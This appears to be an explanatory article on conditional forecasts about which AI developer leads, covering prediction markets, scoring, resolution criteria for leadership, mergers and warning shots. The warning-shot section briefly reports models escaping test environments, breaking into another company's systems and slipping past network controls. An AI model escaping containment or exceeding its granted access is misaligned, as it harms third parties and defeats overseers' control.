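# Conditional forecasts about which AI developer leads and what follows

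## What is a conditional forecast, and why ask for one about AI developers?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, assuming that another event happens. "There is a 20% chance of a major AI accident by 2030" is an ordinary forecast. "If company X leads in AI at the end of 2027, there is a 30% chance of a major AI accident by 2030" is a conditional one. The assumed event is called the condition, and the probability is usually written P(outcome | condition), where the bar means "given".

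Forecasters have made conditional forecasts about wars, elections and share prices. In AI, the obvious condition is which of a handful of companies ends up ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and of the societies that govern it. He runs Anthropic, one of those companies, so he has an interest in the claim. But if he is right, a single figure for "the risk from AI" averages over quite different futures, and a separate figure for each possible leader would help. If he is wrong, and competition pushes every developer towards the same behaviour, the separate figures should be nearly equal, which would also be worth knowing.

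### Prices, platforms and scores

Many published probabilities come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 25 cents, a trader who puts the event's chance at 30% expects to get back 30 cents on average, so she buys and pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 20% sells, or buys the matching "No" contract, and pushes the price down. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the standard interpretation that a price of X cents implies a probability of X%. This is an approximation, since fees and the cost of tying up money also affect what people will pay.

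Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, bet real money. The Information, a news site, reported that prices on the two markets at one point implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce in the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as smart as a person. Manifold is similar but uses play money, so its traders risk only their standing on the site.

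Other platforms, such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, have no trading. Users enter probabilities, and the platform scores them once the answer is known. On Good Judgment Open (2026), for instance, users forecast which organisation's model will rank first on 18 December 2026 on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam. Metaculus also combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction", which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a wisdom-of-crowds aggregate. Users of scored platforms don't lose money when they forecast carelessly, but these platforms don't need a buyer for every seller, so they can carry questions that few people care about or that will take decades to settle.

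Forecasters commonly use the Brier score to grade probabilities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) defines it as the mean squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

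Calibration is a narrower property, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If three of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster who says 90% for those three and 10% for the other seven is slightly too cautious, so her calibration is imperfect, but she gets a better score of 0.01 because she can tell the questions apart. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

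A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Li and colleagues tested language models on resolved Polymarket questions and compared them with a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" results. That constant, which ignores the content of every question, scored about 0.216 on the more recent questions. Constant forecasts score much better when events are rarer. If only 5% of events in a set happen, answering 5% every time scores 0.0475. A low Brier score on questions about unlikely AI disasters may therefore reflect only that the disasters are unlikely.

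### How the numbers fit together

The definition of a conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The probability of B given A is the share, among futures where A happens, in which B also happens. If a developer has a 50% chance of leading, and there is a 5% chance that it leads and an accident follows, then the chance of an accident if it leads is 5/50, or 10%.

When exactly one of several conditions must come true, the conditional forecasts also fix the overall one. This is the law of total probability:

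P(B) = P(A₁) × P(B | A₁) + P(A₂) × P(B | A₂) + … and so on through every condition.

Suppose that one of three developers will lead, with these chances:

| Developer | Chance of leading | Chance of the outcome if it leads | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Third | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 17% |

The overall chance of the outcome has to be 17%. If a separate market on the same outcome trades at 25 cents, the two sets of numbers cannot both be right, and a trader could profit from the gap. She buys three joint contracts, each of which pays $1 only if a given developer leads and the outcome occurs. At prices in line with the table, they cost 5, 6 and 6 cents, or 17 cents in total. Together they pay $1 whenever the outcome occurs, whoever leads, so she can sell the same payout on the separate market for 25 cents. Before fees,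 she keeps 8 cents whether or not the outcome occurs.

On a platform without trading, nobody has that incentive, and the contradiction can remain for years. Readers also can't tell from the contradiction alone which number is wrong. If the conditional chances and the 25% are right, the third developer's chance of leading must be at least 50%, rather than the 20% in the table. If the leadership chances and the 25% are right, the conditional chances are too low by 8 points on average. The 25% itself could also be wrong.

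The probability of an outcome given a leader, P(outcome | leader), also differs from the probability of that leader given the outcome, P(leader | outcome). In the table, an outcome is three times as likely under the third developer as under the first. Yet if the outcome occurs, the chance that the first developer was leading is 5/17, or 29%, not far below the third developer's 35%, because the first was much more likely to lead. Readers can easily confuse the two probabilities when they see headlines about "the riskiest lab".

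Metaculus offers a format called a "conditional pair" for the simplest case, where a condition either happens or doesn't. Users forecast a "child" question twice, once for each answer to a "parent" question. In the example Metaculus used to introduce the format, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community forecast was 56% if Bing reached that share and 44% if it didn't. The overall forecast must lie between those two numbers, and it is closer to 44% the less likely Bing is to succeed. The 12-point gap measures how much news about Bing should change a forecast about Alphabet. Two people can agree on the chance of each event and still disagree about that gap, and asking for the pair reveals the disagreement.

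Breaking a forecast up like this can also change the forecaster's mind. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. She then estimates how likely a related development is, and how likely the event would be with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13%. The new figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but a critic can now see three separate judgments and dispute the one that looks wrong, which is harder to do with the original 10%. Molly thinks this matters most for disruptive technologies, where experts disagree about the underlying mechanisms as well as the probabilities.

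### Who would use the answers

Two AI developers have made promises that depend on who is ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", which applies if the company has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic still listed this version as current in December 2026.

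The first half of that condition may be close to holding. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined in November that it had met a threshold in the policy for AI-driven acceleration of research, based on what it expects from future models. According to Zinner, the policy ties that threshold to its definition of "highly capable". The second half is a forecast about rivals, which Anthropic has to make to apply its own rule. An outsider who wants to know how likely a delay is has to estimate both the chance that Anthropic leads by enough and the chance that it keeps the promise if it does.

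In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The condition itself included a probability, since a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company's 2026 principles contain no such promise, according to Euronews (2026). So a forecast of what OpenAI would do if a rival pulled ahead should probably differ now from one made in 2018, even if no estimate of who leads had changed.

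Conditional forecasts can also help investors value an AI developer's shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-offering documents as claiming that its business will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to speed up its own research. An investor who takes that claim seriously has to value the shares in each case, then weight the two values by how likely each case is.

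The evidence for funders and governments is more limited. A former Metaculus employee wrote in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* that some of the platform's partners look at its questions to inform grantmaking and policymaking, and that they often ask for more written reasoning with the numbers. Conditional forecasts could inform several kinds of decisions. A funder choosing between work with one developer and work on industry-wide rules would want to know whether the risk differs much depending on which developer leads. A competition regulator reviewing a merger between two AI companies would want to know the chance of a bad outcome with and without the merger, although the merger might not be the cause of any difference between the two.

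### An existing forecast of who leads

Metaculus already has forecasts for one form of the first ingredient, the chance that each developer leads. In August 2025 it opened the question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). When 61 forecasters had answered, they gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, and Metaculus' figures had changed little by about November 2025. The most recent percentages available, from around June 2026, appear beside another Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* They show 78 forecasters giving Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% and "Other" 10.5%. Most of Anthropic's gain came from a fall in the smaller contenders' share. A later Metaculus listing shows 98 forecasters, which is still few compared with the roughly 1,900 people who have forecast on the platform when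 the first general AI system will arrive.

The scheduled resolution date is 1 January 2076. The question will presumably settle much sooner if AGI arrives when Metaculus users expect it, and their central estimate in that later listing was November 2030. But forecasters could wait half a century for a score. That delay would also make a real-money version awkward, because a buyer who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 15 cents today for a certain dollar in 2076, unless the market pays interest on his stake.

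Metaculus also has questions about what follows AGI, but the ones in these listings do not separate the answers by developer. In mid-2026, its forecasters gave a 5% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. Even without a conditional question, the law of total probability limits what the same crowd could consistently believe about each company. If Alphabet has a 33.1% chance of being first, its chance of such dominance if it is first cannot exceed 5/33.1, or about 15%. For Anthropic the ceiling is about 19%. These ceilings are loose, and the two questions may have drawn different people, but a forecaster who gives Alphabet a 40% chance of economic dominance if it reaches AGI first disagrees with at least one of the published numbers.

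### Leaders, mergers and warning shots

Leadership is the easiest condition to work with. With a rule for ties and an "other" option, exactly one option will turn out to be true, so the chances add up to 100% and one of the conditional forecasts will eventually be tested against what happens. Several of the candidates also have a substantial chance of leading, so small price errors don't change their conditional probabilities much. If a contract on a developer's lead costs 50 cents, an error of half a cent in the joint contract changes the implied conditional probability by one percentage point.

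The same error is serious for a merger between two AI developers, because any particular merger is unlikely. Suppose a contract on the merger costs 2 cents and the joint contract on the merger and the outcome costs 1 cent, which implies a conditional probability of 50%. If the joint contract should have cost 0.5 or 1.5 cents, the correct probability was 25% or 75%, respectively. The overall forecast for the outcome doesn't help us choose between them, because an event with a 2% chance hardly affects it. The merger will probably never happen, and in that case nobody will learn which conditional forecast was right.

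A warning shot is an AI incident alarming enough that it might change how developers or governments act. Warning shots are also rare, and they are harder to define. One forecaster may picture a model escaping from a test environment and another an accident with hundreds of deaths, so their conditional forecasts will differ even if they agree about everything else. If a question counts an incident as a warning shot only when governments respond to it, the chance of a government response given a warning shot is 100% by definition, and the forecast is uninformative. Molly rules out conditions like this, whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome.

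Metaculus asked when AGI would arrive if three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities before 2026, and when it would arrive if they did not. Fifteen forecasters answered, and their central estimates were May 2030 with the constraints and April 2028 without them. The labs did not meet the condition, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and no one can test the two-year delay it implied.

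Combining conditions makes things worse, because each added condition multiplies the number of forecasts needed. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that covering every combination would take a prohibitively large number of markets. With six possible leaders, one possible merger, and one kind of warning shot that may or may not occur, each outcome already has 24 combinations of conditions, most of them unlikely.

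## When does a developer count as leading, a deal as a merger, or an incident as a warning shot?

Small differences in resolution criteria, the written rules that determine a question's answer, can change who "leads". *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual industry review State of AI Report, grades the review's own past forecasts, including a 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. It counts this as a hit because Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached first place on a web-development leaderboard in July 2026, but it notes that the lead was on one task and not overall. In late August the same model ranked ninth on a different coding leaderboard. A forecast that a Chinese lab would lead in coding that summer could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on which leaderboard was used to settle the question.

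### Two rules for the best model

Many of Polymarket's markets on the best AI model use Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on the company that owns the top-ranked model at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. If two models share the top rank, the one with the higher score wins, even if both scores round to the same number. If the unrounded scores are also identical, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Anthropic would beat OpenAI.

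Arena publishes its ranking with and without "style control", a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers whether or not the content is better. When Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking and GPT-4o mini fell. The end-of-year market uses the ranking without style control. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* had nearly the same title but used the ranking with style control, so two such markets could pay out on different companies on the same day.

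Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* sets the terms for a contract on the best coding model. It uses LiveBench, a set of tests with objectively checkable answers. The winner is the company whose model has the highest "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date. If companies tie for first, the $1 payout is split between them and rounded down to a whole cent, so a "Yes" contract pays 33 cents in a three-way tie. Kalshi ignores any corrections LiveBench makes afterwards. If a new model entered both leaderboards at 11 a.m. on 31 December, it could win Polymarket's market but would be too late for Kalshi's.

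Traders need this precision because vague rules lead to disputes over money, but readers can easily forget how narrow the questions are. For example, Prediction Hunt, a site that compares odds, treats Kalshi's contract as the same question as a Polymarket contract on which company will first reach an Arena score of 1550. It averages the two prices, so the 37.8% it showed for Anthropic at one point isn't the probability of either event.

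### The August gap, and a winner nobody listed

In late August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led LiveBench's coding average with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. In *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰*, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported that traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic in Kalshi's contract for 31 December. It also reported that a panel of eight unnamed members gave median forecasts of 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

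Most of this roughly 25-point gap probably reflects different expectations about new models. Seven of the eight panellists thought the biggest potential change was a version of GPT-5.6 under OpenAI's Codex coding brand, though no such version existed yet. The traders seem to have given more weight to Anthropic's existing lead.

The wording of the contract could explain a small part. Kalshi listed nine companies, and if any other company wins, "Yes" contracts on all nine pay nothing. The panel's median probability that an unlisted company would win was 9.5%. This was a realistic possibility, since the fifth-placed model in August came from Abacus.AI, which Kalshi had not listed. Abacus.AI had made the model by training Kimi K3 further, and it scored 82.47, compared with 81.45 for Kimi K3. A small company can therefore overtake the developer whose model it started from, which raises the question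 of which should count as the leader.

With a 9.5% chance of an unlisted winner, the nine fair prices should add up to about 90.5 cents. Rescaling them to 100% gives a conditional forecast of each company's chance of winning, given that a listed company wins. On the panel's numbers, Anthropic's chance would then be 35.0/90.5, or about 39%, still far below 60%. Conditional questions built on these nine companies also need a tenth branch for "any other company". Without it, applying the law of total probability gives the wrong overall forecast.

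### A day, a year or a threshold

The order of the leading models can change within days. On an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compiles from many tests, first place changed companies at least twice between 24 October and 18 November 2026. On 24 October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 55 points, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google followed with 53 each. Four days later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). On 18 November, the firm ranked another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

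Google probably met the condition "leads on 31 October", but three weeks earlier or later the leader would have been another company. The October answer also depends on counting Carbon, which only selected users could access at the time. If the rule had counted only models open to everyone, Anthropic would probably have stayed in first place.

"Leads for a year" is a much stronger condition. If first place changes companies at random times, once a month on average, the chance that a leader keeps it for a whole year without a break is e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000. A forecast with that condition could almost never be checked. "Leads on more days than any other company in 2027" almost always has a clear winner, and a company can't meet it with one well-timed release.

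A third way to define the leader is as the first developer to reach a threshold, as in Metaculus' question about who will develop AGI first. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score* has a threshold and a deadline, and a similar market could resolve to the first company to get there. The result would stand even if a rival overtook the winner the next day. It's also possible that no company reaches the threshold in time.

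Anthropic's promise to delay development depends instead on how far ahead the company is. A two-point lead on an index wouldn't be enough. If a forecaster used the Kalshi price as the chance that the promise applies, the estimate would probably be far too high.

### Other measures of a lead, and how developers game them

Developers can also raise a leaderboard score without building a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck moved each score up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the best score would on average be about 10 points too high. New votes after publication gradually remove the effect of luck, but not any advantage from tailoring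 a model to what voters like. Arena disputed parts of the study, and several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

The clearest case of tailoring, which doesn't depend on that study, came in April 2025, when Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had placed second on Arena. The model that placed second was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released to the public. Arena later added the public version, and it ranked far lower. A market that settled between the two rankings would have paid out based on the first.

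An index of many tests is harder to game than a single leaderboard, but its publisher chooses the tests and their weights, and can change them before a question settles. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure is more relevant to risks from AI that works on its own, but the estimates have wide margins of error, so they often won't show which of two leading developers is ahead.

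Revenue is a better measure of economic power. Auditors check it, and a company can't raise it much with one good week. But it is a poor measure of who has the most capable model, and Alphabet's accounts cover far more than AI models.

An accident inside a developer may involve a model that the public has never used. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Unreleased models don't appear on public leaderboards, so a developer can lose first place by being careful. "OpenAI leads on Arena" is therefore true only if OpenAI has an excellent model and was willing to release it. A question about internal models would avoid this problem, but outsiders can't settle it unless developers share their results or let an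 auditor see them.

### Which deals are mergers?

Two deals by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, show how hard it is to define a merger between AI developers. In February 2026, SpaceX combined with xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. Later that year it bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, and DevOps.com reported that it had renamed the product Grok Build (*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, December 2026).

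If the condition is "two AI developers merge", the xAI deal probably doesn't count, because SpaceX wasn't an AI developer before it. The Cursor deal is less clear, because SpaceX owned an AI developer by then, but Cursor was best known for a product that ran on other companies' models. A purchase also might not count as a merger. If the condition is "the number of companies training frontier models falls", neither deal obviously meets it.

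The deals also complicate questions about which developer leads. Polymarket pays out on the company that "owns" the top model, and its rules give xAI as an example of a company name. If a Grok model came first after February, a trader could argue that the owner was SpaceX. Polymarket would probably pay holders of the xAI contract anyway, but a careful question would state what happens when a listed company changes owner.

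Some deals have many of the effects of a merger without one company buying the other. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival AI developer, including two of its founders, and paid to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company, so a rule that required one company to buy the other would not count this deal. Yet the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it was a merger under British law, before clearing it. In 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive. A rule that required a majority stake would miss that deal.

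Forecasters can widen the definition to include such deals, for instance by counting any deal where one developer licenses another's models and hires over half of its research staff. A wider definition can make the conditional probability less sensitive to small price errors. In the earlier merger example, an error of half a cent changed that probability by 25 percentage points. If the wider definition raised the chance of a qualifying deal from 2% to 10%, the same error would change it by only 5 points. But the forecast would then average over very different deals. A full merger between two of the largest developers could affect safety differently from a licence that lets a failing start-up repay its investors.

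Forecasters can be tempted to widen a definition when they grade a prediction. The State of AI Report once predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. When grading the forecast, the report broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit, partly because large technology companies were designing their own chips.

### Which incidents are warning shots?

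The AI safety researcher Leo Gao wrote a definition for the Manifold question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* It resolves "yes" if a single event directly causes several major AI organisations to change direction sharply at about the same time and put much more effort into alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). A series of small events doesn't count, nor do separate events that each change one organisation. At one point, traders gave "yes" an 18% chance.

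Even these criteria leave gaps. They require "more than 2" labs in one sentence and "at least two" in another. The list of organisations includes both Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, so one company's change of direction might count twice. Anthropic isn't on the list. Gao wrote that he would use his judgment in ambiguous cases, so traders also had to predict how he would decide them.

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are good tests of the definition. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese site 日本時事新聞 (2026) says in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in its report on the incident, published on 26 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused one kind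 of training on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

This sounds like a sharp change of direction, but a single event may not have caused it. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

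The condition also requires other developers to react. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said after OpenAI's announcement that it didn't need to slow down. In late September, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If so, Anthropic made these changes after its own models had escaped from test environments, which makes this a separate event. Anthropic also isn't on Gao's list. On the written criteria, the July incident looks like a "no".

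The second incident began on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The pause also covered running those models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), while ChatGPT stayed available to the public. The pause lasted 11 days, so a question about pauses of "at least two weeks" would count the one OpenAI announced in August but not this one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the safeguards it now uses.

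Gao's definition also gives a "no" here, since one developer paused. Definitions based on harm give the same answer, because the incidents did too little harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework for complying with laws on advanced AI defines systemic risk as events that could cause over 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Nobody died in either incident, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. But if a question kept the word *could*, forecasters would have to argue about what might have happened if nobody had stopped the model. OpenAI doesn't use a single definition itself, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that its older safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

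A definition could also use loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains the five levels of severity in a report from the think tank. At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still reverse the situation. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, and a model may be hiding what it does or working against safety measures. In September, OpenAI's staff could still stop the model, which suggests level 3 at most. The July incident is more debatable, because the models got past safety controls and harmed another company before OpenAI's staff regained control.

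| Definition of a warning shot | July break-in | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets past its developer's controls and reaches the internet | Yes | Yes |
| A developer pauses some frontier training afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| One event makes several developers change direction | Probably not | No |
| Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | No | No |
| People may be unable to reverse the loss of control | Debatable | No |

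Two of these definitions include a response by developers. As the first section explained, that makes a forecast of the response useless. It also distorts forecasts of later outcomes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, a serious AI incident happens in 400, and developers respond sharply in 100 of those 400. A catastrophe later happens in 5 of the 100 futures with a response, 60 of the 300 with an incident but no response, and 60 of the 600 without an incident.

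The same set of futures can make a warning shot a sign of higher or lower catastrophe risk, depending on how the term is defined. If "warning shot" means any serious incident, the chance of a catastrophe is 65/400, or about 16%, after a warning shot and 60/600, or 10%, without one. If it means an incident with a sharp response, the chance is 5/100, or 5%, after a warning shot and 120/900, or about 13%, without one.

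It therefore seems better to define the incident by what happened and forecast the response separately. But someone still has to notice the incident. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the biggest warning shot so far was an attack on the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026, in which a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT, and that the press barely covered it. Anyone resolving a question from news reports might have missed it.

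### What a complete question specifies

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists five things that every conditional forecast should specify. Abaluck, an economist, wants regulators to use forecasts made by AI models with access to developers' internal information, and he thinks the questions should be as precise as contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi. His example concerns a future OpenAI model.

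| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI makes GPT-7 generally available to software developers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Places and people covered | Anyone, anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

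The example is much clearer than "a disaster after GPT-7", but less precise than Kalshi's contract, which specifies the source of the answer, the minute when it counts and what happens in a tie. Abaluck gives examples of enhanced safeguards, such as identity checks for customers with high-risk biology questions, but doesn't say how many OpenAI would need or who would judge whether GPT-7 contributed "substantially".

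Questions about leadership omit the causal role more often than any other component. "If Anthropic leads at the end of 2027, what is the chance of a major AI accident by 2030?" could mean an accident involving Anthropic's models or one involving any developer's. A forecaster who trusts Anthropic but expects its rivals to cut corners to catch up would give a low probability for the first and a high one for the second.

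## What happens to a bet or a score when its condition never occurs?

A site might ask, for each of six developers, what would follow if that developer led. Barring a tie, at most one of the six conditions will come true, so nobody can check the forecasts for the rest. Markets usually refund bets on conditions that don't occur, and platforms that score forecasts ignore those forecasts. Both practices give people little reason to think hard about an unlikely condition.

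### Two ways to bet on a condition

Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of leading at the end of 2027, and a major AI accident has a 30% chance of following if it does. A trader can bet on the accident with a called-off contract, which refunds her the price if the developer doesn't lead. If the developer leads, the contract pays $1 if an accident follows and nothing otherwise. It should cost 30 cents. Because of the refund, the fair price doesn't depend on how likely the developer is to lead.

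A joint contract pays $1 only if the developer leads and an accident follows. With a 40% chance that the developer leads and a 30% chance of an accident if it does, the contract's fair price is 12 cents. Dividing that by 40 cents, the price of a contract on the developer leading, gives the 30% again.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, builds joint contracts by splitting a dollar. In his example, a dollar splits into one contract that pays $1 if the US moves troops and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together they are worth a dollar because exactly one of them will pay. Each contract splits again according to whether there is a war. Traders can then swap contracts on "troops and war" for contracts on "troops", and the exchange rate is the conditional probability of war if the troops move. In the AI example, 100 joint contracts trade for 30 contracts on the developer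 leading.

A trader can also reproduce the called-off bet without a refund by buying 100 joint contracts and 30 contracts that pay $1 each if the developer doesn't lead.

| Holding | Cost | Leads, accident | Leads, no accident | Doesn't lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 called-off contracts | $30 | $100 | $0 | $30 |
| 100 joint contracts | $12 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 contracts against the developer leading | $18 | $0 | $0 | $30 |

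The last two rows together cost $30 and pay the same as the first row in every case. If she holds either version to the end, she ties up $30 until she knows who leads, and for longer if the developer leads.

Joint contracts alone tie up only $12. If the true chance of an accident is 40%, their expected profit is $4, the same as for the called-off contracts. But she loses the $12 if the developer doesn't lead, and she has to trust the market's estimate of a 40% chance that it will. If the true chance of its leading is 28%, her joint contracts are worth $11.20, so she has overpaid even though she was right about accidents.

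### Why rare conditions attract so little money

A trader with $100 can buy about 333 called-off contracts at 30 cents each. If the true chance of an accident when the condition occurs is 40%, the contracts would then pay $133 on average, for a profit of $33. But if the condition has only a 3% chance of occurring, her expected profit is 3% of $33, or about $1. She could earn $4 by leaving the money in a bank for a year at 4%. The condition would need more than a 12% chance of occurring for the bet to do better than the bank.

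Much larger errors can also persist. If the condition has a 3% chance of occurring, buying at 30 cents earns more than bank interest on average only if the true chance of an accident is above 70%. Betting against the accident never does, because even if an accident were impossible, a $100 stake would earn an average of only $1.29. A price of 30 cents could therefore persist whether the true chance was 0%, 70% or anything in between.

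The 4% is realistic. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates that traders in Polymarket contracts with almost certain outcomes required an average return of 3% to 7% a year for tying up their money, depending on the method. It also notes that Kalshi pays interest on traders' collateral and that Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-running positions. If the stake earns as much as it would in a bank, the trader keeps the whole extra $1. But $1 doesn't pay for much research. To expect $100, she would have to stake $10,000, and in a small market a bet of that size would move the price against her.

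Joint contracts look better on this measure. When the condition has a 3% chance, they cost 0.9 cents and are worth 1.2 cents, so a $100 stake has an expected profit of $33, but the trader loses the whole stake 98.8% of the time. If the condition's true chance is 2%, the contracts are worth only 0.8 cents, so a one-percentage-point error about who leads outweighs a ten-point error about accidents.

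The incentive is weaker still if the price helps decide whether the condition occurs. A comment on the LessWrong post *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives the example of a market at 10% that a trader thinks should be at 5%. If such a low price means that the organisers will drop the plan, she expects a refund and has no reason to correct the price.

### Scores for the branch that happens

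Scored platforms have a similar problem, although they don't tie up money. Metaculus scores only the half of a conditional pair whose condition comes true, according to its *FAQ*.

The chance that a forecast will never be scored doesn't give forecasters a reason to lie. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews ways to reward answers that nobody can check, and points out that good scoring rules still reward honesty when scoring is unlikely but possible. Multiplying every possible score by the same small probability doesn't change which answer is best.

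Voiding a forecast when its condition doesn't occur reduces the reward for effort. Suppose some research would move a forecaster from 30% to the correct 40%. If the condition occurs, her expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.24. But if the condition has a 3% chance of occurring, the expected improvement is only 0.0003, so a careless guess barely worsens her expected score.

Track records also grow slowly. To distinguish these two forecasts with reasonable confidence, a platform would need to score about 400 independent questions like this one. If every condition had a 3% chance of occurring, the platform would have to post about 13,000 questions to get that many scored. Some questions take decades to resolve. When Metaculus launched conditional pairs, one was whether the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines matched human intelligence by 2040.

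The forecasts that get scored are a biased sample because their conditions tend to be the likely ones, which forecasters probably know more about. Someone who understands Google well and guesses about its rivals will have an excellent record if Google leads. Forecasts that share a condition are also scored together or not at all, so 50 forecasts about a world where Anthropic leads will produce either 50 scores or none. Good scores in ordinary circumstances are weak evidence of accuracy in unusual ones.

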